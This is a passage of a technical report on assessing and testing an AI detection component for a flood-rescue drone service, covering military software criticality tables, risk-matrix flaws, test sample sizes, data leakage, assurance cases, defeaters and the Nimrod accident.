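The last column matters to anyone who buys a model from a supplier that won't reveal the model's design. The buyer can't finish the analysis for an index of 1 and has to record a high risk, however good the test results are. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

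### The flood service's index

A missed person can die, so the AI component belongs in the catastrophic column. Its row depends on what the coordinator does.

If the coordinator looks only at flags, the component fits category 2, because each flag calls for immediate action and a missing flag can let someone die. The index is 1. A cautious team might choose category 1 because nobody else would notice a missing flag, but the index would be the same.

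Category 3 would relax the index from 1 to 2, but it requires several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. A coordinator who watches all the footage is only one safeguard, so on a strict reading the index stays at 1 until the service adds more.

| Who or what could catch a miss | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the coordinator looks only at flags | 2 | 1 |
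| The coordinator, who watches all footage | 2 on a strict reading, 3 on a lenient one | 1 or 2 |
| The coordinator, a second viewer and boat crews who search streets without flags | 3 | 2 |

The safeguards must also be independent of the fault they are meant to catch. Rain on the lens blurs the picture for the AI component, the coordinator and the second viewer. The boat crews are therefore the only real safeguard of the three against that hazard, and the index is still 1.

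The definition of category 4, which would give an index of 3, doesn't fit here because someone has to send a boat to prevent the death. A supplier might still argue for category 4 because the coordinator makes every decision.

The team should choose the category based on what people do in a real flood. The coordinator may be assigned to watch all the footage but not do so in practice, so somebody should observe an exercise before the team claims a lower index. If the service later removes the second viewer to save money, it has to rate the component again.

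Moving from an index of 1 to 2 removes only the analysis of code. That can save a lot of work on conventional software, but less on a trained model, whose behaviour engineers can't work out by reading its code. They should still read the ordinary code that decodes the video, handles damaged frames and draws the flags. For the model itself, the team has to choose a substitute for code analysis, such as a close examination of the training data.

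Once this work is complete, optional guidance in the standard helps engineers rate the risk from any software defect. They count the independent interlocks or human actions that could still prevent a catastrophic mishap. The risk is high if there are none, serious if there is one, medium if two and low if three. The count ignores how well each safeguard works, so a coordinator who spots six in ten of the people the AI component misses counts as much as an interlock that never fails. If two such coordinators made independent errors, both would overlook, on average, 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 of every ten people the component misses, but two people looking at the same grainy picture will often overlook the same person.

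### Mission losses that injure nobody

The severity table has no category for a reconnaissance drone that misses a convoy without causing injury or damage. The department's definition of financial loss covers repairs, replacements, clean-up, injuries and liabilities, but not the value of a failed mission. A team that used the table anyway would have to rate the missed convoy as negligible, so even a drone that missed every convoy would present only a medium risk.

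The team can fix this by asking for approval to add a column for mission harm. A catastrophic loss might be one the commander can't recover from in time, and a critical loss might be one that forces a second mission. The criticality table then works as before. If the commander relies on the drone alone to decide whether a road is empty, its classifier has an index of 1 even if no one is likely to be hurt.

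MITRE's interview method covers such losses from the start. Ward and colleagues define severity as the size of the negative effects on assets, operations, individuals, organisations, the nation or society. Severity and likelihood each have five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and a matrix from the US standards institute NIST converts the two ratings into a risk. For example, very high severity and low likelihood give a moderate risk.

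The interviewers can then make an initial ranking of the risks by comparing each one with the level the interviewee would accept. A moderate risk to the mission can therefore rank above a high risk that the organisation is willing to accept. This approach suits mission losses because a commander may tolerate late reports on one operation but not on another.

The labels don't match those in the military standard. A single death is enough for the department's top category, whereas MITRE's "very high" requires multiple severe or catastrophic effects. Interviewees can also choose between two likelihood scales. If the flood service uses its system in six floods a year and the flags freeze in two of them, the likelihood is moderate on the events-per-year scale but high on the events-per-use scale. Ward and colleagues warn against comparing risk levels from people who used different scales.

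MITRE's ratings also don't specify how much analysis or testing to do. A team could use the interview to find and rank its mission losses, then use the military table to decide how much work each one needs.

### Attempts to adapt the scheme to machine learning

The Air Force command that maintains MIL-STD-882E drafted a revision F in January 2021. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that the draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and noted that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software. The drafters planned a separate criticality matrix and index for AI but had finished neither.

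Green also describes work by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer who proposed 14 level-of-rigor tasks for AI, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks a team carries out depends on how much confidence it needs. Each task includes questions to help developers judge the safety and reliability of the AI function. For a trained model, these questions are more useful than an instruction that only says to analyse the code.

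Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* identifies the parts of the US Army Aviation and Missile Command's software safety regulation that need to change for AI. These include the criteria for severity and software control, the level of rigor and the way engineers assess defects. The command's safety office has begun to update the regulation accordingly.

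Mutuel sorts AI by its relationship with people, from tools that assist them to systems whose decisions nobody can override. The flood service's component would count as assistance. That label could mislead a team, because a coordinator who looks only at flags depends completely on the component. The military control categories handle this better because they account for what happens when the software is wrong.

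The Army office also wants to combine the risk from equipment with the risk from how soldiers use it. Its engineers have usually assessed the two separately. In a trial on future Army aircraft, System-Theoretic Process Analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases for several disciplines. Mutuel considers the method promising but incomplete. Neither the Army's work nor the 2021 draft has yet produced a finished replacement for the criticality table.

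### Where the revision stands

US policy favours outside standards over government ones where they are practical, so the Pentagon's working group first looked for a replacement. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the group identified 31 candidates and found only one, GEIA-STD-0010, worth a full evaluation. It rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and its wording would not have bound contractors.

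In September 2023 the department issued Change 1 to Revision E, which added the protection of civilians. The changes Hales lists don't affect the severity, probability or software tables. The working group's technical members then compiled the list of 62 gaps, ranked them by priority and suggested a correction for each. DeLuca and Vega reported plans for six meetings between August and October 2024 to review the list. Their slides give the number of gaps but don't describe them, so it is unclear how many concern AI. The Air Force would publish any approved revision in stages, first as Revision F and then as Revision G.

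The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is Revision E with Change 1, is the edition in force. Revision F has not replaced it, and the Department of the Air Force was still referring to Revision E in May 2026. Anyone writing a plan now should use the 2023 edition, write down any adaptations for AI and get them approved.

### Criticisms of risk matrices

Risk matrices are popular because people can read them at a glance, but they can rank risks badly. Tony Cox's article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", as summarised by Julian Talbot (2018), showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. It can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

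MIL-STD-882E has both problems. With the example figures, "remote" covers everything from one in a million to almost one in 1,000. Suppose one fault would cost $10 million and has a probability of two in a million. It is catastrophic and remote, which makes it a serious risk, but the expected loss is $20. Another fault would cost $9 million and has a probability of nine in 10,000. It is critical and remote, which makes it a medium risk, but the expected loss is $8,100.

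The errors get worse when severe mishaps are rare and mild ones are common, as they often are. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that a matrix can then do worse than a random ranking. In a simple example, severity and probability each run from 0 to 1 and count as high above 0.5. A hazard is a medium risk if one of the two is high, and a low risk if neither is.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
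|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

The hazard with the lowest rating has more than twice the risk of the others. Anyone who relied on the ratings would put it last, whereas someone who guessed would sometimes put it first.

Ratings are also a poor guide to spending. Suppose the flood service can afford either a second viewer or a backup radio mast. The viewer would cut expected deaths from 0.4 to 0.16 per flood, which leaves the risk rated high. The mast would cut expected deaths from radio failure from 0.002 to 0.0005 per flood, which lowers that risk from high to serious. The viewer would save 160 times as many lives, even though only the mast would change a rating on the matrix.

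Adding up risks causes a similar problem, because a team can lower its ratings by splitting hazards more finely. Ten separate catastrophic hazards, each with a probability of one in 2,000, would each be rated serious. If the team logged them as one hazard, its probability would be about one in 200 and it would be rated high.

People also disagree about what the words mean. According to the Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted verbal descriptions very differently even after receiving specific guidelines. One engineer may call a death "likely to occur sometime" and another "unlikely, but possible", and that difference alone moves a catastrophic hazard from high to serious. The post also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If most hazards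 get one of two scores, a slight change of mind about one hazard can move it past many others.

Scores can look more precise than the judgements behind them. MITRE's report template subtracts the acceptable risk from the assessed risk and gives results such as "+2", although nobody has measured the distance between "low" and "moderate". The flood service's figure of 0.0008 deaths per person also looks more precise than it is, because it depends on a guess that one in 25 unseen people dies.

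Julian Talbot defends matrices but concedes that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. In a separate reply to Cox, he objects that the article's only table of consequences was a poor example and that it grouped probabilities without properly describing the levels. Better definitions should reduce disagreement between raters, but they don't fix the ranking errors. The military standard defines its financial categories exactly, and the $20 risk still ranks above the $8,100 one. There is little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions in practice.

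A team without figures can still reasonably use a matrix to sort hazards roughly and show which need a senior decision. The flood service can reduce rating errors by having two people rate each hazard separately and discuss any difference before agreeing on a code. It should record the estimate and its source beside the code, so that testers know which guesses to check. When choosing between two measures, it should compare how many deaths each would prevent and how much each would cost.

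## Planning tests that can support the claims

Some of the flood service's risk ratings depend on guesses, such as how many visible people the AI component misses. Testers can replace these guesses with measurements, but a measurement supports a claim only as far as the test resembled a real rescue. The team therefore has to decide what to test, with whose data and on how many people, and should decide this before anyone sees a result.

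### Four levels of testing

Testers can examine the model alone, the integrated system, people using the system, or the whole operation in realistic conditions.

| Level | What testers do | What they can find that the level below can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run recorded footage through it and compare its flags with the reviewers' list of visible people | How often it misses people in each condition |
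| Integrated system | Fly the drones and process live video on the control-room computers | Lost frames, overloaded computers, flags that appear too late |
| People using the system | Give a coordinator four video feeds and a ringing telephone | Flags that the coordinator overlooks, doubts or trusts too much |
| Operational conditions | Run a full exercise with boats, bad weather, tired crews and volunteers to rescue | Problems that depend on the surroundings, or on people outside the control room |

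Suppose the model flags 97 of every 100 visible people in recorded footage. During live flights the radio link loses frames, and the system flags only 94. The coordinator sends boats to 90 of those 94, and in a full exercise the boats reach 84 in time. The head of operations mainly needs the last figure, although all four are correct.

The model may change before it reaches the control room. Suppliers often compress a model to make it run faster on a customer's computers, and the compressed version can make different mistakes. Testers should measure the version the service will use.

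Tests with people should include faults as well as normal operation. For example, testers could freeze the flags without warning and time how long the coordinator takes to notice. The participants should be real coordinators, because the supplier's engineers know how the model usually behaves and would notice sooner.

A full exercise costs far more per case than recorded footage, so the service can afford only a few. It can use footage to measure miss rates precisely, and exercises to find out whether anything in a real operation would change them. Testers could not have learned from recordings how the volunteers on the roof would react to a hovering drone. When an exercise exposes an equipment fault, testers can often reproduce it hundreds of times in the control room.

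### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the US military tests AI-enabled and autonomous systems in operational conditions. It doesn't bind a civilian rescue service, but the service can borrow from it. The department distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Purpose | May the developer see it? | Flood example |
|---|---|---|---|
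| Training | Teach the model | Yes | Footage from the supplier's summer exercises |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust the training settings | Yes | Other footage from the same exercises |
| Test | Assess the finished model | Yes, developers and testers share it | Footage that both sides use to compare versions |
| Independent test | Judge performance in operational conditions | No | Footage of winter floods in towns the supplier has never filmed |

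The dataset names can mislead a reader. A supplier may truthfully report a 2% miss rate on "the test dataset", but that dataset is shared, so the supplier could have adjusted the model until it did well there. Supporting the claim requires a result from the independent test dataset.

The independent test dataset must share no items with the other three datasets. It should represent the mission, including both familiar and new conditions, and allow for faulty inputs such as corrupted video. It may include synthetic images. The programme manager appoints a trusted agent to help maintain the data, and the planning documents define how the dataset will grow.

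The Department of Defense also requires the following in a programme's overall test strategy:

- Data cards, which describe how people collected, processed and used the data. The flood service's card might reveal that the supplier took every training image between May and September.
- Model cards, which describe what the model is for, how well it performs and where it performs badly.
- A strategy for evaluating safety in critical AI functions. The flood team could link every high-rated hazard in its log to a test.
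- A strategy for evaluating how well people and the AI work together.
- A monitoring plan to identify changes in the design or environment that may require more testing.

The strategy must also name the model's performance measures, such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and it can be useless for a search. If only 200 of 10,000 frames show a person, a component that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

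Recall is the share of visible people that the component flags, and precision is the share of flags that show a person. A component that flags 190 of 200 visible people and raises 60 flags on logs has a recall of 95% and a precision of 190 / 250 = 76%. The flood service's requirement covers only recall, so the team should add a limit on false alarms before testing begins.

The department calls for rigorous statistics but doesn't fix a sample size or a confidence level. Each programme has to choose its own.

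### Guidance for generative AI and reinforcement learning

The December 2024 manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the flood component did. It excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the results of its own choices) and other advanced types of AI. The department said it would update the manual as test procedures for these types matured.

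Newer guidance fills part of the gap. Two days after the manual took effect, CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced assessments and tools for leaders of generative AI projects. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, is for government teams that test systems during development. It warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and recommends involving testers early and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs where possible. It leaves the emerging problems of testing generative AI and a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to future releases.

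*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), a survey by a data scientist at a defence contractor, gives more practical help with language models. It lists conditions that testers can vary, including the user's experience, typing errors, obsolete documents and questions that the available documents cannot answer. Its suggestions are not binding on any programme.

Civilian bodies are also working on test methods. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of practices for testing language models with standard sets of questions. In August, it published another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests. The method covers language models and agents (AI systems that use tools and carry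 out long tasks). NAAIMES (2026), a set of international best practices, excludes agents because testing them raises extra questions of method, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

For now, a military programme that wants to test a generative model has to assemble its procedure from several such documents. It should also check for a newer edition of the manual, because DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, said in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) that it would overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals.

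### How many people the test needs

The flood service claims that the AI component misses at most 5% of visible people within the operating limits. In the test, each visible person is one case.

The simplest plan allows no misses. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the component would flag each person with a probability of 0.95, and it would flag *n* independent people in a row with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The team wants such a component to have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

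0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The test therefore needs 59 people. If the component flags all of them, the team can claim a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. That confidence level means that a component with a miss rate of 5% or more would pass at most one such test in 20, not that this component has a 95% probability of being good enough.

Stricter limits need much larger tests. For a limit of one in 1,000, the same calculation gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, or 2,995 people without a miss. The number needed is roughly three divided by the limit. Testers would need about three million cases without a failure to show that a failure is "improbable" under the military's example figures, which means a probability below one in a million. For such rare failures, a team usually has to rely on safeguards and design arguments as well as tests.

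The same mathematics limits what a small exercise can prove. If the system finds all 20 volunteers, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)).

### Giving a good component a fair chance

The 59-person test protects the public from a bad component, but it is also likely to reject a good one. Suppose the true miss rate is 3%, comfortably within the requirement. The chance of passing is 0.97⁵⁹ ≈ 0.17, so the component would fail about five times out of six. The team would be tempted to explain away the one or two misses, or to repeat the test until the component passed.

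It is better to test more people and allow some misses. Suppose the team wants a component with a 3% miss rate to pass 80% of the time and one with a 5% miss rate to pass at most 5% of the time. The team can use the normal approximation to estimate how many people to test.

With *n* people and a 5% miss rate, the expected number of misses is 0.05*n*. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically varies by chance, is √(0.05 × 0.95 × *n*) ≈ 0.218√*n*. To keep the chance of passing down to 5%, the pass mark must be 1.645 standard deviations below the expected number:

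pass mark = 0.05*n* − 1.645 × 0.218√*n*.

With a 3% miss rate, the expected number is 0.03*n* and the standard deviation is about 0.171√*n*. For an 80% chance of passing, the pass mark must be 0.842 standard deviations above the expected number:

pass mark = 0.03*n* + 0.842 × 0.171√*n*.

Both conditions hold when 0.02*n* ≈ 0.502√*n*, so √*n* ≈ 25.1 and *n* ≈ 630. The pass mark is then about 22.5, so the plan allows up to 22 misses.

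Smaller plans that allow some misses lie between these two. In each row below, a component with a 5% miss rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| People in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 3% | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 23% | 76% |
| 208 | 5 | 40% | 98% |
| 630 | 22 | 80% | Over 99% |

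The right test size depends on the miss rate the team expects from the component. If early results suggest a rate near 1%, a test with 208 people is enough. If they suggest 3%, the service can pay for the larger test or ask the supplier to improve the model first.

The observed miss rate must be well below the limit. Suppose the component misses 12 of 300 people, or 4%. It fails even though 4% is below the limit, because a test of this size allows only eight misses. The result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6.4%.

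The team also has to choose the confidence level. For a mishap that can kill, it might prefer 99%, which raises the minimum test size from 59 people to 90, assuming no misses. Whoever will accept the remaining risk should agree to these figures before testing starts.

### Frames from the same flight

These calculations assume that every case is independent, but people filmed on one flight share the same light, rain, water and camera. If glare hides one of them from the component, it will probably hide others too.

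Suppose the testers take ten frames from each flight, each showing a different person, and the correlation between the results for any two people on a flight is 0.3. The correlation would be 0 if missing one person did not change the chance of missing another, and 1 if the component always flagged either everyone on a flight or no one.

Let *v* be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single result. For ten independent results, the variance of the total is 10*v*. With correlation, each of the 10 × 9 ordered pairs adds another 0.3*v*:

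10*v* + 90 × 0.3*v* = 37*v*.

The variance is 3.7 times as large, so the testers need 3.7 times as many frames for the same precision. In general, with *m* frames per flight and a correlation of *r*, the multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The flood service therefore needs 630 × 3.7 = 2,331 frames instead of 630.

| Frames per flight | Multiplier | Frames needed | Flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 630 | 630 |
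| 2 | 1.3 | 819 | 410 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2,331 | 234 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 6,111 | 204 |

Taking 30 frames per flight instead of ten adds almost 3,800 frames for reviewers to label but saves only 30 flights. Each flight provides the equivalent of at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, independent cases, however many frames the testers take. If the testers treated all 2,331 frames as independent, they would overstate their precision by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9.

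The team can estimate the correlation from a small pilot and then adjust the plan. It should also spread the flights across different days and places, because flights over the same flood resemble each other too. A statistician can account for several levels of grouping in one model. NIST tried such statistical models on results from 22 language models and reported that in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

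### Testing generative models for consistency

A generative model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, because its word choice is usually partly random. Suppose the flood service wants a language model to turn boat crews' radio messages into a list of people awaiting rescue. Testing each message once would show how often the model is right overall, but not whether it can handle a given message reliably.

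In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four related questions, varying names, word order or layout, and ran each of the 544 questions six times on 18 models. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on four tries at all four questions in a family.

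The researchers estimated the stricter score from the six runs. A question's score is the chance that four of the six runs, picked at random, are all correct. If a model is right in *c* runs, this is the number of ways to choose four from *c*, divided by the 15 ways to choose four from six. With five correct runs, the score is 5 / 15, so a single mistake reduces it from 1 to one third. The score for a family is the product of its four questions' scores.

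Models that score similarly on a single try can differ much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on consistency. A buyer who compared only the single-try scores might have considered the two almost interchangeable.

Mistakes were also unevenly spread. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, on average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

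As a safeguard, the flood service could run each radio message through the model three times and alert the coordinator when the lists differ. That would catch many of the occasional errors, but it could miss a message that the model misreads the same way every time. Testers need to try different wordings to find such messages. In one family of four versions of a question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused little trouble.

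Kelly and colleagues chose questions because they had made at least one earlier model fail, so their figures don't predict error rates on ordinary work. The service has to test with its own messages to learn its own error rate. On the original questions in the final set, individual human answers were 91% correct. Each person answered only once, so the study doesn't show how consistent people would have been.

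Tests should use the same settings the system will use in service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% on consistency when it could reason at length, but 35% at a low-effort setting. An operator that tested the model with lengthy reasoning and then switched to low effort to save time would have no test evidence for the setting in use.

Repeated runs don't replace independent cases. If the service writes each of 59 radio messages in four ways and runs each version four times, it has 944 results but only 59 independent cases. If the model gets all 944 right, the service can claim at 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such messages would cause at least one error in 16 such runs.

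The team then has to define what counts as an error. O'Brien notes that varied answers can all be acceptable, and that the problem is a model switching between acceptable and unacceptable ones. Two lists may describe a house differently as long as rescuers would send a boat there using either one, but leaving out a child is an error. She also suggests asking "Are you sure?" to see whether the model abandons a correct answer, and including questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". For instance, if a crew reports only "people on the roof", the model should not supply a number.

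Testers often use a second AI model to grade thousands of answers. When Kelly and colleagues did this, an audit by another model found that only about 3% of the answers graded wrong might have been acceptable, but it didn't cover the answers graded right. For a rescue service, an error that the grader accepts is more dangerous than a correct answer it rejects, so people should also check a random sample of the answers graded right.

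### Leaked test data

A test dataset has leaked if the developer has used it, or information about it, to improve the model. This is often unintentional. For example, if someone shuffles all the frames before dividing them into training and test data, two almost identical frames from the same second of video can end up in different datasets. The datasets share no frames, but the developer has in effect trained the model on a test frame. To prevent this, the team should keep all the frames from each flight in one dataset, and preferably all the frames from each flood.

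A reviewer can check for leaks between training and test data by comparing the lists of flights, dates and places for each dataset, then using software to search for near-identical images. If the component misses 2% of people in the test footage but 9% in new footage of similar conditions, the test footage may also have leaked into the training data. If the supplier keeps its training data secret, testers can use cases newer than the model instead.

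Scores can leak information too. A supplier that receives a detailed result after each attempt can adjust the model to the hidden data without seeing the images. Even without adjustments, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose ten different versions each have a 5% miss rate and a 5% chance of passing their own fresh test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. A reviewer should ask for a log of every attempt, including failures, with the date the supplier learned each result.

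Public tests are especially vulnerable because developers can train models on them. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which developers submit models for testing on data they cannot see. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, so few buyers will find a test of their own task there yet.

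### Unrepresentative conditions

A large, independent dataset can still produce the wrong result if it has the wrong mix of cases. If the component misses 1% of people on roofs and 15% of people partly under water, its measured miss rate depends on the proportion of each in the dataset.

| | Share of people under water | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 5% | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.7% |
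| Real flood | 40% | 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 15% = 6.6% |

The component would easily pass the 630-person test and then fail to meet the requirement in service. Testing on more footage of the same kind would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

To detect this, a reviewer can list the conditions within the operating limits, such as heights, light levels, clothing and depth of water, and count the test cases for each. A count of zero means there is no evidence for that condition. The reviewer should compare the proportions of test cases with records of past floods and ask for a separate miss rate for each important condition. If the service wants to claim a miss rate below 5% for people under water, the test needs to include at least 59 of them.

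The reviewer should also check which cases the testers left out. If the two people who judge who is visible in the footage already know whom the component missed, they may decide that the difficult cases weren't visible. They should label the footage before the component processes it, and the team should report how many cases it excluded and why.

### Changed thresholds

The flood test has two thresholds, the pass mark of 22 misses in 630 and the component's alert threshold, which is the minimum confidence at which the model draws a flag. Changing either one can turn a failure into a pass.

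A pass mark that matches the result too closely is the usual warning sign that someone changed it after the test. If the limit was 22 misses in the plan, the test produced 26, and the limit in the report is 27, the reviewer should find out who changed it and when. Dated copies of the plan make this easy, especially if someone outside the project keeps one. The reviewer should also compare the planned number of cases with the number tested, because a team that stops testing as soon as the results look good has also departed from the plan.

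The alert threshold is harder to check because the supplier may have a legitimate reason to adjust it. Suppose the component has these results:

| Alert threshold | Miss rate | False flags per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 40 |
| High | 8% | 6 |

A supplier could report a 3% miss rate in one part of its report and six false alarms an hour in another, although no version of the component achieves both. A reviewer should confirm that all the figures come from the same run, then compare the threshold in the test log with the one on the control-room computer. The two thresholds may differ because someone raised one after a coordinator complained about false alarms.

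Some changes are justified, such as when the team discovers during a trial that its definition of "visible" doesn't cover a person waving from a window. The team can correct the definition, record the reason and have the change approved, but the footage that prompted the correction can no longer serve as independent evidence. The team should apply the new definition to footage that nobody has scored yet.

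## Arguing that the system is fit for use and accepting the remaining risk

After testing, the head of operations has to decide whether to use the system in a real flood. The assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, has to show why the test results justify using it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the AI component misses at most 5% of visible people". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts that readers can trust. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

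The argument is easy to leave out because it often seems obvious. When the AI component passes its independent test, the result supports a claim about real floods only if the test footage resembles real floods, and somebody has to explain why it does. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls this kind of supporting statement a "side claim".

Kapusta and colleagues give every system the same top-level claim. Within its scope, it will do what it is meant to do without creating unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. The flood service has to turn these general terms into something people can check. The scope is the operating limits. The intended outcome might be that a boat reaches at least 80 of every 100 people visible from the air within an hour. A risk is acceptable if the official responsible for that level of risk is willing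 to sign for it. The team can then divide the claim into five parts:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The AI component misses at most 5% of visible people | A pass on the independent test dataset | Few people in the footage were partly under water |
| The control room notices most of the people the component misses | Trials with real coordinators, some with frozen flags | Each trial lasted two hours, but a flood can last for days |
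| Boats reach at least 80 of every 100 visible people within an hour | Two full exercises | The volunteers knew that a drone was coming |
| The team has found the important hazards and dealt with each one | Hazard log, with a check on every measure | Nobody can prove that the log is complete |
| The other four claims will stay true in service | A named owner, a budget and a schedule of checks | Nobody has carried out any of these checks yet |

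More footage can fix the first weak point. The last can be fixed only over time, because the evidence for the fifth claim consists of promises that have yet to be kept. Whoever signs off on the remaining risk should also remember that the top-level claim doesn't cover people indoors or under trees, whom the drones can't see.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends keeping the argument about risk separate from the reasons for trusting its evidence. In the flood case, the rate at which the drones miss people belongs in the main argument, and the testers' qualifications belong in a linked one. Otherwise, readers have to search through details of the testers' training to find the miss rate.

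### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why its support might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which the flood service might meet as follows:

- A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim. In an exercise, the AI component missed four of 12 people standing in water.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. The people who labelled the test footage already knew whom the component had missed.
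- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The test was sound, but all the footage came from calm mornings.

A team that only collects favourable evidence can do a lot of work without learning much about whether the system meets its requirements. Suppose the flood team is 50% confident that the component meets its winter requirement. It could run another test on summer footage, which the component would pass 95% of the time if it meets the winter requirement and 80% of the time if it doesn't. A pass would multiply the odds by 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19 and raise the team's confidence to only 54%. For a test on winter footage, those pass rates might be 80% and 5%, so a pass would multiply the odds by 16 and raise confidence to 94%.

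The two passes look equally good in a folder of results. A team that first asks what it would see if the claim were false is more likely to choose the winter test.

Recording a defeater also obliges the team to deal with it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording defeaters, which they turned into a standard card. For the flood service, a card might look like this:

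| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | The component may miss people who are partly under water |
| Who and when | A boat crew, after the March exercise with model version 3 |
| Where it applies | Any street where the water is more than waist-deep |
| Why it matters | These people are in the most danger, and the test footage contained few of them |
| How the team responded | The supplier retrained the model, and testers then ran it on new footage of 90 people in water |
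| What remains | The component missed three of the 90, and all three were in muddy water |
| When to reopen it | After any change of model or camera, or any flood with muddier water |

Gohar and colleagues also want teams to keep the objections they reject, because a later reviewer can learn as much from rejected objections as from accepted ones. Two case studies showed that the cards are workable, but the researchers have not yet tested them with users.

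AI can help produce defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 defeaters that an AI system generated for two industrial cases. One objection was that the protection system for CERN's Large Hadron Collider relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses. Generating a long list of objections takes little effort, so a reviewer should judge a case by how well the team answered them.

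### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case, an older and narrower kind of assurance case, had described it as safe.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who had led the official inquiry, describes how this happened. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

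Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry, which blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already assumed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for fire hazards.

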